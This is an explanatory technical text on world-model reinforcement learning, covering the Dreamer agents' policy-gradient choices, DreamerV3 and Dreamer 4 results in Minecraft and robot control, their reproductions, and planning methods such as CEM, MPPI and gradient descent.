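The λ-return measures how good an imagined rollout was. Training the actor also requires working out how to change its parameters to raise that return, and the versions of Dreamer use two methods to do this.

The original Dreamer backpropagates through the learned dynamics. Every step from the action to the predicted return is a neural network, so the chain rule can compute how a small change in the action would change the return. For an action that affects only the next state, this is

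dR/dθ = dR/ds′ · ds′/da · da/dθ

where θ stands for the actor's parameters, a for the action and s′ for the next state. Random sampling would normally break this chain. Dreamer therefore writes the action as a = tanh(μ + σε), where the actor outputs μ and σ, and ε is random noise drawn separately. With ε held fixed, the action changes smoothly with the actor's parameters. The resulting gradient gives a direction, for instance that moving the gripper slightly to the left would raise the predicted return.

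The alternative is a score-function gradient, usually called REINFORCE. It treats the rollout as a trial and needs no derivatives of the model. For each sampled action, training minimises

−sg[R − v(s)] · ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the actor gives to action a, and sg is the stop-gradient from the previous section. An action becomes more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. Subtracting the critic's estimate reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because the estimate doesn't depend on the action.

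Suppose the critic's value for state 0 in the example was 0.5. The correct return of 0.60 makes the first action slightly more likely. If the reward head misses the lift, the return is 0.39, and the same action becomes less likely. If it predicts the false reward at state 2, the return is 1.05, and the update raises the action's probability more than five times as strongly as it should.

Researchers usually compare the two methods by their bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true gradient, and variance is how much estimates scatter around their average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. REINFORCE is unbiased but has high variance, because a single number, the return, combines the effects of many random choices. Backpropagation usually has lower variance because it uses the slope of every predicted step.

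Contact can undermine this advantage. Suppose a grasp succeeds only if the gripper's position a is to the right of 0. The actor samples a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 cm. Moving the mean 0.1 cm to the right would raise the success rate from 50% to 54%. But the reward is flat on both sides of 0, so its slope is zero at almost any sampled position, and backpropagation doesn't move the mean. REINFORCE moves it to the right on average, because the successful samples all lie there.

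A learned reward head usually turns such a jump into a steep but continuous slope. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't solve the problem. Only a few samples land on the slope, where the gradients are enormous. A small batch often contains none of these samples, so its gradients are close to one another but all wrong.

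Long rollouts can also make gradients very large, because backpropagation multiplies one derivative per step. If each step makes a small change 1.5 times as large, 15 steps make it more than 400 times as large. A short horizon with a critic at the end limits this growth. The problem is less severe when motion is smooth. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) trains a drone by backpropagating through full rollouts of 150 steps, though in a hand-written simulator.

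Onoda and colleagues tested how much the two problems matter in practice. On standard robotics tasks in differentiable simulators, they mixed both gradients at each time step, giving more weight to whichever had less variance. This worked well without any test for jumps, so variance seems to have been the greater obstacle in those tasks. The result may not carry over to a world model, since a network can predict the next state quite accurately and still have badly wrong derivatives. An unbiased gradient also doesn't correct the model's errors, because it is unbiased only for the return that the model predicts.

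Dreamer's developers changed their choice over time:

| Version | Continuous actions, such as joint movements | Discrete actions, such as button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Backpropagation | Backpropagation with straight-through gradients |
| DreamerV2 | Backpropagation | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, first version of the paper (January 2023) | Backpropagation | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, revised version | REINFORCE | REINFORCE |

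For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues found that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari and backpropagation substantially better on continuous control. When they removed REINFORCE from an Atari agent that used both, it lost much of its performance, doing worse on 44 of 55 games and better on five. They suspected that the cause was bias in the straight-through gradients, which backpropagation needs for discrete choices. But DreamerV2's latent states are discrete in the control tasks too, so this bias cannot always make backpropagation the worse method.

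The revised DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE throughout, which suits the goal of using a single configuration for every task. Other methods still backpropagate through imagined rollouts. For example, *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) fixes the random noise in each rollout and applies the chain rule through all of its steps.

### Exploration and the scale of returns

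An actor trained only to raise its return may settle too early. If pushing the red block to the edge of the table once led to a successful grasp, the actor might do so every time and never try grasping the block where it lies. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied. For discrete actions, the entropy is

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

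Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.69, while two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. The original Dreamer had no entropy bonus and relied on the noise added to its actions.

The right size for the bonus depends on the rewards. A bonus that keeps exploration going when returns are around 1 has almost no effect when they are around 1,000. DreamerV2 used a weight of 0.001 for Atari and 0.0001 for continuous control. DreamerV3 keeps the weight at 0.0003 and rescales the returns instead. Its actor minimises

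L = −Σₜ { sg[(Rₜ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)] · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH }

where η is the weight of the entropy bonus and S measures the spread of recent returns. To compute S, DreamerV3 takes the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in each batch and smooths it over time. Using percentiles keeps a few unusually easy episodes from stretching the scale.

If most returns lie between 0 and 200, their range S is 200, and an action that did 20 better than expected counts as 0.1. If they lie between 0 and 0.05, S is less than 1 and the formula leaves them unscaled, because it never divides by less than 1. This limit matters when rewards are rare. Before the arm has ever lifted the block, the differences between its returns are mostly prediction errors. Dividing by their tiny range would magnify these errors until they outweighed the entropy bonus, and the actor would stop exploring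 because of noise. Hafner and colleagues report that common alternatives, such as dividing by the standard deviation, can fail in this way, and that they found no settings that made these alternatives stable across all their tasks.

### DreamerV3's results

The first Dreamer had already shown that imagination training could work well on simulated robots. *Dream to Control* reports an average score of 823 out of 1,000 on 20 control tasks after 5 million environment steps. PlaNet scored 332, and D4PG, a strong model-free agent, needed 100 million steps to reach 786. However, Dreamer's developers used different settings for tasks with discrete actions.

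Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight benchmarks with the same learning rate, loss weights and other training settings. They compared it with PPO, a widely used model-free method that limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO also used a single configuration, chosen to perform well across the benchmarks. Most of the other competitors were specialised algorithms with published scores. In the table, "steps" means interactions with the game or simulator in each task.

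| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps | Measure | DreamerV3 | PPO | A strong specialised rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million | Median, human player = 100 | 830 | 180 | MuZero, 693 |
| Atari, little data | 26 | 400,000 | Mean, human player = 100 | 125 | 11 | IRIS, 105 |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 | 50 million | Normalised mean | 66 | 43 | PPG, 65 |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | 100 million | Mean, human = 100, capped | 71 | 36 | IMPALA, 66 (1 billion steps) |
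| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 | Varies | Mean over categories, % | 63 | 47 | Bootstrapped DQN, 57 |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | Mean score out of 1,000 | 754 | 215 | D4PG, 733 |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million | Mean score out of 1,000 | 786 | 206 | DrQ-v2, 705 |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million | Mean return | 9.1 | 5.1 | IMPALA, 7.1 |

DreamerV3 beat PPO by a wide margin almost everywhere, but several of its leads over specialised algorithms are small. The ProcGen result comes from a single training run per game, so a difference of one point means little. On Atari with little data, another agent had a slightly higher median, 51 against 49. EfficientZero reached a mean of 190, but it used altered game settings, which makes the comparison difficult. The DMLab result is stronger because DreamerV3 used a tenth of IMPALA's data.

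DreamerV3's single configuration does not fix the replay ratio or the model size. The researchers chose a replay ratio for each benchmark, from 32 to 1,024, to fit the number of steps allowed. They used the 12-million-parameter model for robot control and the 200-million-parameter model elsewhere. A person applying DreamerV3 to a new robot would still have to choose both settings, but not the many loss weights and learning rates that usually need tuning.

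DreamerV3 scored 0.01 out of 1 in BSuite's exploration category, while Bootstrapped DQN, which is designed to explore, scored 0.68. DreamerV3's entropy bonus keeps the actor's choices varied, but it doesn't reward the actor for seeking out situations the model hasn't learned. That could matter for a robot arm that has to make a long series of precise movements before its first reward.

The robotic tasks were the 38 in the two control benchmarks, all run in simulation. They include balancing a pole, making two-legged and four-legged bodies walk, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and turning an object with a simulated finger. Results varied considerably by task. With images as input, DreamerV3 scored 904 on the hard version of the finger-turning task, where DrQ-v2 scored 247, but only 589 on spinning an object with the finger, where DrQ-v2 scored 862. Training took about 0.1 days on one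 graphics processor for each image-based task. None of the tasks required the robot to pick out one object among several similar ones. The results are also not direct evidence about training on a physical robot, which other researchers have since tried with Dreamer.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft was a test of whether the same procedure could handle a much longer task. The player explores a randomly generated world, gathers materials and crafts tools. Finding a diamond takes a sequence of 12 items, beginning with a log and including stone and iron pickaxes. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode, and small rewards or penalties for gaining or losing health. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image along with its inventory and health. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play.

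Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents in Minecraft for 100 million steps each, without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. All ten found at least one diamond. The baselines, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, got no further than the iron pickaxe, even though the researchers had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for the game. An earlier agent, VPT, had obtained diamonds by copying recorded human play before reinforcement learning, using 720 graphics processors for nine days. Each DreamerV3 agent used one graphics processor for about nine days.

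At the end of training, the agents still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, while experienced human players typically need about 20 minutes. The game was also easier than the standard version in some respects. Blocks were set to break faster because an agent that samples its actions at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break them at normal speed, and crafting an item took a single action.

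The rewards for earlier items were probably essential. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value. The critic estimates rewards beyond the 15-step rollout, which covers less than a second of play, but discounting leaves a diamond ten minutes away with almost no value. The earlier items gave each agent a nearer goal. A robot arm rewarded only for finishing a long assembly would have no such intermediate rewards.

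All of this learning depended on online play. An agent obtained its first diamond after about 30 million steps, which Hafner and colleagues equate to 17 days of playing time, and the full 100 million steps amount to about 58 days. The researchers could run 64 copies of the game at once, but a laboratory with one robot arm would have to collect the same experience in real time. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that a successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds with no online play, after learning only from previously recorded data.

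## Dreamer 4: learning from recorded video with a transformer world model

DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft after playing for the equivalent of 58 days, far more practice than most physical robots can get. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues presented in September 2025, learns from a fixed set of recordings and plays the game only when it is evaluated.

If the policy learns an action that works only in the model, there is no new experience to correct it, so the model has to be accurate about a wide range of situations before the policy starts training in it. Hafner and colleagues dropped the RSSM, which is small and fast, because it is difficult to scale to varied and detailed data. Dreamer 4 also plays a harder version of Minecraft than DreamerV3 did. It receives only a 360-by-640-pixel image, without a separate inventory list, and it crafts by moving a mouse through the game's menus.

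The new world model is a transformer, a network that represents its input as vectors called tokens and uses attention to let each token draw on others. An RSSM stores all its information about earlier frames in one state, which it updates at every step, whereas a transformer can attend directly to the earlier frames within its context. For Minecraft, that context is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If a blue block hides the red one for longer than that, the model has no record of where the red block was, though an RSSM could in principle still store its position.

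The transformer is also much larger. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Training has three phases:

1. Pretrain a tokenizer, which compresses each frame, and a dynamics model, which predicts the compressed frames.
2. Add a policy head and a reward head, and train them on the recordings.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with the transformer frozen.

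### Compressing the frames

The tokenizer is a transformer with 400 million parameters. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compresses the whole frame from 691,200 numbers to 8,192, a reduction by a factor of about 84. The dynamics model receives these 8,192 numbers as 256 tokens of 32 numbers each.

The tokenizer learns by reconstructing video frames. Its loss adds the squared pixel error to 0.2 times a perceptual error, which compares the original and reconstructed frames using features from a pretrained vision network. Training hides a random share of the patches, from none to 90%, and the tokenizer has to fill them in. The researchers found that this masking made the layout of the predicted videos more consistent. After training the tokenizer, they froze it and trained the dynamics model on its output.

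In DreamerV3, the KL loss also shaped the latent state by making it easier to predict. In Dreamer 4, only reconstruction determines what the latents contain, so a small red block still gets no special weight. The latents also remain holistic, because nothing assigns tokens to individual objects.

### Turning noise into a frame

DreamerV3 represents several possible futures with categorical variables, while Dreamer 4 uses flow matching, a form of the diffusion methods behind most image generators. Flow matching turns random noise into a sample step by step.

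Let x₁ be a data point, such as a compressed frame, and x₀ a sample of Gaussian noise of the same size. The signal level τ sets the mixture of the two:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is clean data. The network f receives x_τ and τ and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the data:

L = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate a sample, the program begins with noise and repeatedly moves a distance d along the predicted velocity:

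x_{τ+d} = x_τ + d · f(x_τ, τ)

Suppose a tall block falls left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability, and generation starts from a noise value of 0.8. Pure noise contains no information about the fall, so the best guess at the clean value is the average, 0. A single step of size 1 would therefore end at 0, which represents a block that has fallen neither way. With a perfectly trained network, four steps of size 0.25 change the value to 0.60, 0.49, 0.62 and finally 1.00, which represents a block that has fallen right. Starting from −0.8 would produce a block that has fallen left.

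A compressed frame has thousands of numbers instead of one, and diffusion models typically need 64 or more steps to generate it well. Each step runs the whole network, so long imagined rollouts are very slow.

Shortcut models reduce the number of steps by giving the network the step size d as an extra input. For the smallest step size, the network trains on the flow-matching loss above. For every larger size, it learns to reach the same point in one step as it would in two half-steps. The program computes the velocity b′ of the first half-step, moves to the intermediate point, computes the velocity b″ there, and uses the average (b′ + b″)/2 as the target.

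In the example, the first two quarter-steps go from 0.8 to 0.49, so the network learns a velocity of −0.63 for a half-step from the start. The other two go from 0.49 to 1.00, a velocity of 1.03. The network learns the average of the two velocities, 0.20, for a full step. A full step at that velocity goes from 0.8 directly to 1.00, a jump that plain flow matching got wrong.

In a video, each frame also has to follow from earlier ones. During a rollout, those earlier frames are the model's own predictions, which have flaws that don't appear in clean recorded frames. A model trained only to predict the next frame from clean recordings therefore gets no practice with such flaws. Diffusion forcing addresses this by giving every frame in a training sequence its own random signal level. The model learns to denoise each frame and also uses it as context for later frames, so it learns to work from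 histories of varying quality.

### The shortcut-forcing loss

Dreamer 4 combines these two methods into what its developers call shortcut forcing. Let z be the clean latents of a sequence, z̃ the noised ones, a the actions, and τ and d the signal level and step size for each frame. The dynamics model predicts the clean latents, ẑ = f(z̃, τ, d, a), and minimises

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² for the smallest step size

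L = (1 − τ)² ‖(ẑ − z̃)/(1 − τ) − sg(b′ + b″)/2‖² for larger ones

The expression (ẑ − z̃)/(1 − τ) converts the prediction into a velocity for comparison with the two half-steps. The factor (1 − τ)² brings the error back to the scale of the first line, and sg is the stop-gradient. Training multiplies the loss by 0.9τ + 0.1, which gives a nearly clean frame up to ten times the weight of pure noise. At low signal levels, the best prediction is close to the average of the data, so the model has little to learn.

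Standard shortcut models output a velocity instead of a clean sample. A velocity contains the noise x₀, so the network has to output values that vary at random from one entry to the next. This works when a model generates a whole video at once, but when it generates frame by frame, small errors in these values enter the history and affect each later frame. Hafner and colleagues suggest that predicting clean latents, which are more regular, reduces the risk of such errors building up.

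Dreamer 4 generates each frame by running the dynamics model four times with a step size of 1/4. It also adds slight noise to the past frames the model receives. The noise masks small flaws in the model's own predictions, and the model has learned from training on noisy histories not to depend on their finest details.

Training on noisy histories does not by itself prevent drift. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares training methods on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. Diffusion forcing, which trains the model on noisy histories, made it more robust to noisy context, but its rollouts could still drift. They also resembled the real videos less closely than rollouts from a model trained on clean histories. The comparison did not include Dreamer 4's other changes to the loss.

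### What each change contributed

The Dreamer 4 team started from a plain diffusion-forcing transformer and added one change at a time, training each version for 48 hours. Each model then generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames, with actions from a fixed policy. The team scored the videos by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips. Lower scores mean more realistic video. They measured generation speed in frames per second on one H100 graphics processor. Minecraft itself runs at 20 frames per second.

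| Change, added to those above it | Speed | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-forcing transformer, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut model | 9.1 | 329 |
| Output clean latents instead of velocities | 9.1 | 326 |
| Compute the loss on clean latents too | 9.1 | 151 |
| Weight the loss by signal level | 9.1 | 102 |
| Alternate short and long training sequences | 9.1 | 80 |
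| Look back in time only in every fourth layer | 18.9 | 70 |
| Share stored keys and values between attention heads | 23.2 | 71 |
| Restrict those layers to attention over time | 30.1 | 91 |
| Add register tokens, which serve as working memory | 28.9 | 91 |
| 128 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 25.7 | 66 |
| 256 tokens per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Changing the output from velocities to clean latents made almost no difference until the researchers also changed the loss. Together with the weighting, these changes cut the distance from 329 to 102. When the researchers put velocities back into both the output and the loss of the finished architecture, the distance was 124. Some of the other changes lowered quality to gain speed, which let the team use more tokens per frame.

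FVD is a limited test of an imagined rollout. The researchers computed it on chunks of 16 frames, less than a second of play, which is too short to show much about whether a wall stays where the player built it. FVD also measures whether clips look realistic, not whether the actions would have caused what they show.

### Adding a policy and a reward

In the second phase, the developers insert agent tokens into the transformer. The tokens receive a task, such as "mine iron ore", and small output networks, called heads, use them to predict actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead. The policy head learns to copy the recorded player's actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The reward head learns from event labels in the recordings to recognise when a task has succeeded. Each of the 20 tasks gives a reward only on completion.

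The agent tokens can attend to all the other tokens, but no other token can attend to them. Otherwise the dynamics model could use the task to predict the future. Recordings labelled "mine a diamond" often contain diamonds, so the model might learn to predict a diamond whenever that is the task, regardless of the player's actions. Because attention runs one way, the task can influence the predicted future only through the policy's actions.

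The choice of training sequences carries a similar risk. Half of each batch is a uniform sample of the recordings, and the other half consists of sequences in which the player completes one of the tasks. The policy copies only the successful half, so it learns from good examples. The dynamics loss applies only to the uniform half, to avoid what the researchers call "optimistic generations". If 10% of attempts in the uniform half succeed, then 55% of attempts across both halves do, and a dynamics model trained on both would predict success far too often. Reinforcement learning in that model would then reward careless attempts because the model wrongly predicts that they will succeed.

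### Reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts

The third phase is meant to improve on behaviour cloning, which can at best reproduce what the recorded players did. Dreamer 4 generates a rollout with a stretch of recorded play as context, sampling actions from the policy head and frames from the dynamics model. The reward head scores each predicted frame, and a new value head, the critic, learns from λ-returns as in earlier versions. This phase updates only the policy and value heads. Updating the whole transformer gave small further gains but took more computation, because the model had to keep training on its earlier losses to preserve what it had learned.

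Dreamer 4 starts one rollout from each context rather than one from every recorded state, which saves memory and allows more varied contexts.

The policy objective also differs. For each imagined state, the advantage A = R − v is the λ-return minus the critic's estimate. DreamerV3 scales its updates by the size of the advantage, but Dreamer 4 uses only the sign, a method known as PMPO. It divides the imagined states into a set D⁺ with advantages of zero or more and a set D⁻ with negative ones, and minimises

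L = (1 − α) · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) − α · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + β · mean over all states of KL[π ‖ π_prior]

The first term makes actions that did worse than expected less likely, and the second makes the others more likely. With α = 0.5, the two sets have equal total weight. Suppose five imagined states have advantages of 5, 0.01, −0.2, −0.3 and −4. The two positive states each get a weight of 0.5/2 = 0.25, even though one advantage is much larger than the other. The three negative states each get 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

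Tasks with large rewards therefore cannot dominate those with small ones, and the returns need no rescaling. The method also limits the damage when the reward head wrongly predicts an enormous reward. However, a tiny error can reverse an update if it moves an advantage from just below zero to just above.

The last term, weighted by β = 0.3, compares the policy with π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase. It penalises the policy for choosing actions that the recorded players would rarely have chosen. If the prior gives one of two actions a probability of 1% and the policy raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.6 nats and adds 0.48 to the loss. Hafner and colleagues say the term is meant to keep the policy's behaviour reasonable. It probably also limits model exploitation, since the dynamics model was trained on few examples of what unusual actions cause. Unlike DreamerV3's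 objective, Dreamer 4's has no entropy bonus.

### Diamonds without playing

The training data was 2,541 hours of video with mouse and keyboard actions from OpenAI's VPT project, which had paid people to play Minecraft. The researchers then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in new random worlds, starting with an empty inventory.

The researchers compared Dreamer 4 with four alternatives. The first was VPT's offline policy, trained to imitate 270,000 hours of web video with machine-generated action labels. The second was a policy trained from scratch by behaviour cloning on the paid players' recordings. The third was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, here Google's Gemma 3. The fourth was Dreamer 4 itself after the second phase. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained a given item.

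| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| VLA | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before imagination training | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

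Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone. It succeeded in only seven episodes, or 0.7%, so the estimated success rate is imprecise. The iron pickaxe results are firmer evidence that imagination training helps. The policy trained in imagination obtained the pickaxe 290 times, compared with 169 for the cloned policy, and took 13.3 minutes on average rather than 17.0. There was little room for improvement on the early items, because the cloned policy already obtained them almost every time.

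A large part of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. The cloned policy made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes when it was trained from scratch and in 16.9% when it started from the pretrained world model. Learning to predict video seems to have given the world model features that were useful for choosing actions, and more useful here than those of Gemma 3.

During evaluation, the agent received its tasks from a fixed script of 25, beginning with ten logs and 20 planks, so it did not have to work out how to reach a diamond. Dreamer 4 is also hard to compare directly with DreamerV3, which reached its rate of 0.4% without recordings or a script, but with simpler crafting and online play.

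### Playing inside the model

A policy that outperforms the recorded players will take actions they did not take. The team tested how the world model responds to such actions by letting a person play inside it with a mouse and keyboard. The player tried 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, each from a starting image.

The player completed 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis, the next-best model, and none in the small version of Oasis or in Lucid-v1. When the player placed a few blocks to begin a wall, Oasis soon generated large structures that the player hadn't built. It had apparently learned the typical look of Minecraft scenes better than the effect of placing a block. Dreamer 4 also ran at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for normal play.

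Its memory was still only 9.6 seconds long, and items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed into other items.

### How many recorded actions the model needs

Videos of people and machines handling objects are plentiful, but few come with a record of the exact actions. Dreamer 4 can train on videos with or without this record. When it is missing, the dynamics model receives a learned placeholder instead and must predict a wider range of possible futures.

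Hafner and colleagues trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They compared the models' 16-frame predictions with unseen recordings, using PSNR to measure how closely the pixels matched and SSIM to measure how closely the local structure matched. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions, and 100% is the accuracy of a model trained with all the actions.

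| Actions supplied | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only for the game's ordinary world, tested in two others | 76% | 80% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment. Minecraft has two other worlds, the Nether and the End, with different scenery and blocks. The model was trained on videos of both without the accompanying actions, and it still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well.

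This is encouraging for robotics, where a laboratory might combine a large collection of videos with a few hours of data from its own robot. But the predictions covered less than a second. Pressing a key also means the same thing throughout Minecraft, while a video of a human hand picking up a block is harder to match to a gripper command.

### What the team showed for robots

The robotics experiment in the Dreamer 4 paper concerns only the world model. The team trained it on SOAR, a public dataset with 180 hours of real robot-arm video at five frames per second and the commands for moving the gripper. The recordings include human-controlled demonstrations and attempts by a learned policy, so they contain failures as well as successes.

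People then steered the predicted robot in real time, having it lift various objects, shift a towel, push a ball down onto a plate, and flip and toss a bowl. Hafner and colleagues judged the physics accurate, and their project page describes the examples as "indicating its promise" for robotics. They did not train a robot policy in the model, so the evidence for imagination training in Dreamer 4 comes entirely from Minecraft. They also ran nothing on a physical arm, so they did not check the predictions against a real robot following the same commands.

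### Reproductions and later uses

Dreamer 4's developers did not release their code, as a programmer's blog post, *Building World Model from Scratch*, notes, so others have had to rebuild it. The most substantial attempt is OpenDreamer, which Diego Martí Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu released on 20 July 2026 with computing support from the company Reactor. According to *OpenDreamer* (2026), an article by the software firm Noqta, the release includes code for training the tokenizer and a 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model on Minecraft video. It still lacked the second and third phases, so it reproduced the simulator but not the agent.

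Like Dreamer 4, OpenDreamer has a dynamics model that outputs clean latents, but its loss measures the error as a velocity. This divides the squared error by (1 − τ)², so at a signal level τ of 0.9 the same error counts 100 times as much as in Dreamer 4's loss. Noqta reports that the OpenDreamer team found this more stable than predicting velocities directly. In the Dreamer 4 team's experiments, most of the gain came from moving the loss, not just the output, to clean latents.

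Another independent project, *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, covers all three phases, including reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. Its published models handle one simulated task, catching a ball in a cup.

Researchers have also adopted parts of the method. *DreamerAD* (2026) combines shortcut forcing with imagination training for self-driving cars, and removing shortcut forcing made the driving significantly worse. *SplatWAM* (2026) applies the shortcut forcing loss to a scene made of small 3D blobs instead of image latents. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a 350-million-parameter world model that follows Dreamer 4's recipe.

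*YAM World Model*, a community project, applies the recipe to a robot arm and shows that pixel scores can mislead. Its developers compared the model's predictions when given the recorded commands and when given commands of zero. The arm almost froze with the zero commands, as it should, but those predictions had the highest PSNR. Most of the scene never moves, so a nearly still image scores higher on this measure than a sharp image of an arm slightly out of place.

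*DreamFAR* (2026) trains a physical robot partly on demonstrations that a person records in a world model, by steering two predicted arms at ten frames per second. Like Dreamer 4, the model trains with a separate noise level for each frame and adds noise to past frames during rollouts, though it is not built on Dreamer 4. The researchers collected 75 demonstrations of putting bags of chips into a basket this way, and 75 more on the real robot. A policy trained on both sets reached 63% average task progress in ten real trials, nearly double the result with the real demonstrations alone. Because it also had twice as many demonstrations, the experiment shows that the imagined ones were useful but not how they compare with real ones. The policy learned by imitating people, without any reinforcement learning in the world model.

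The same team addressed short memory with a model that keeps five seconds of recent frames plus up to eight older ones. It chooses the older frames from moments when a gripper made or broke contact with something. In a test with condiment bottles, a version without the older frames predicted an empty bin when the camera turned back to it, although the robot had already put bottles inside.

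## Choosing actions by searching in a learned model

The Dreamer agents use their world models to train a policy. PlaNet instead searched its model for good actions while acting, and several newer robot planners do the same.

### The planning loop

Most planners of this kind use model predictive control (MPC), which repeats four steps:

1. Encode the latest observation into a latent state z₀.
2. Search for the sequence of H actions whose predicted result scores best.
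3. Execute the first action, or the first few.
4. Observe what happened and return to step 1.

H is the planning horizon. The score can be the discounted sum of predicted rewards over those H steps. If the goal is an image, the planner can instead minimise the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of that image:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors. If the block slides a centimetre further than predicted, the next search starts from where it stopped. The short horizon is harder to overcome. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) point out in *TD-MPC2* that MPC finds only a locally optimal plan. If lifting the block takes 30 steps and H is 5, every plan may have a predicted reward of zero.

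### Three ways to search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) narrows a random search over several rounds. It starts with a Gaussian distribution for each action in a sequence, draws N sequences and scores each one with the world model. It then keeps the K best sequences, called elites, and updates the means and standard deviations to match them. After a fixed number of rounds, the final means form the plan.

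Suppose the arm should push the red block 6 cm to the right, and the gripper starts 2 cm to its left. The planner chooses only the length a of a single push. The model predicts that the block moves a − 2 cm, or not at all if a is less than 2, so the best push is 8 cm. The cross-entropy method (CEM) starts with a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. In each round it draws six pushes and keeps the three with the smallest squared distance between the block's predicted position and the target.

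| Round | Candidate pushes (cm) | Predicted costs | Elites (cm) | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 36, 25, 16, 4, 1, 4 | 6, 7, 10 | 7.67 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 5.5, 6.8, 7.4, 8.1, 8.9, 10.2 | 6.25, 1.44, 0.36, 0.01, 0.81, 4.84 | 7.4, 8.1, 8.9 | 8.13 | 0.61 |

After 12 predictions, the planned push would leave the block about a millimetre past its target. Averaging the elites works well here because they lie on both sides of the best push. But if the gripper could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, the average of the two routes would run into the obstacle.

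Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences, but it weights them by their cost:

wᵢ = exp(−Cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Cⱼ/T)

The new mean is the weighted average of the candidates. With a temperature T of 2, the 7 cm push in the first round gets 69% of the weight, the 6 cm and 10 cm pushes get 15% each, and the rest get almost nothing, so the new mean is 7.31 cm. A lower temperature moves the mean towards the best candidate, and a higher one moves it towards the unweighted average.

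Gradient descent starts from one sequence and uses the derivatives of the model to improve it:

aₜ ← aₜ − η ∂C/∂aₜ

where η is the step size. In the example, the cost is (a − 8)² for any push longer than 2 cm. Starting from 5 cm with η = 0.1, the push grows to 5.6 cm, then 6.08 cm, and each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap. But if the search starts from a push of 1 cm, the gripper never touches the block. A slightly longer push changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move.

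The methods differ greatly in how often they call the model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses a common CEM setting of 300 sequences per round, 30 rounds and a horizon of five model steps, which takes 45,000 one-step predictions per plan. Each model step covers five environment steps, and the robot executes the whole plan before searching again, so CEM makes 1,800 predictions per environment step. MPPI makes as many predictions as CEM for the same number of samples. Gradient descent with 100 updates over the same horizon would need 500 forward predictions, plus 500 backward passes to compute the derivatives.

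### Why gradient search often fails

Despite this advantage, gradient descent did much worse than CEM in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). One task was Push-T, in which a pusher and a T-shaped block must both reach target positions. When the planner executed its first plan without replanning, CEM succeeded in 86% of trials and gradient descent in 28%. In a maze, the figures were 80% and 22%.

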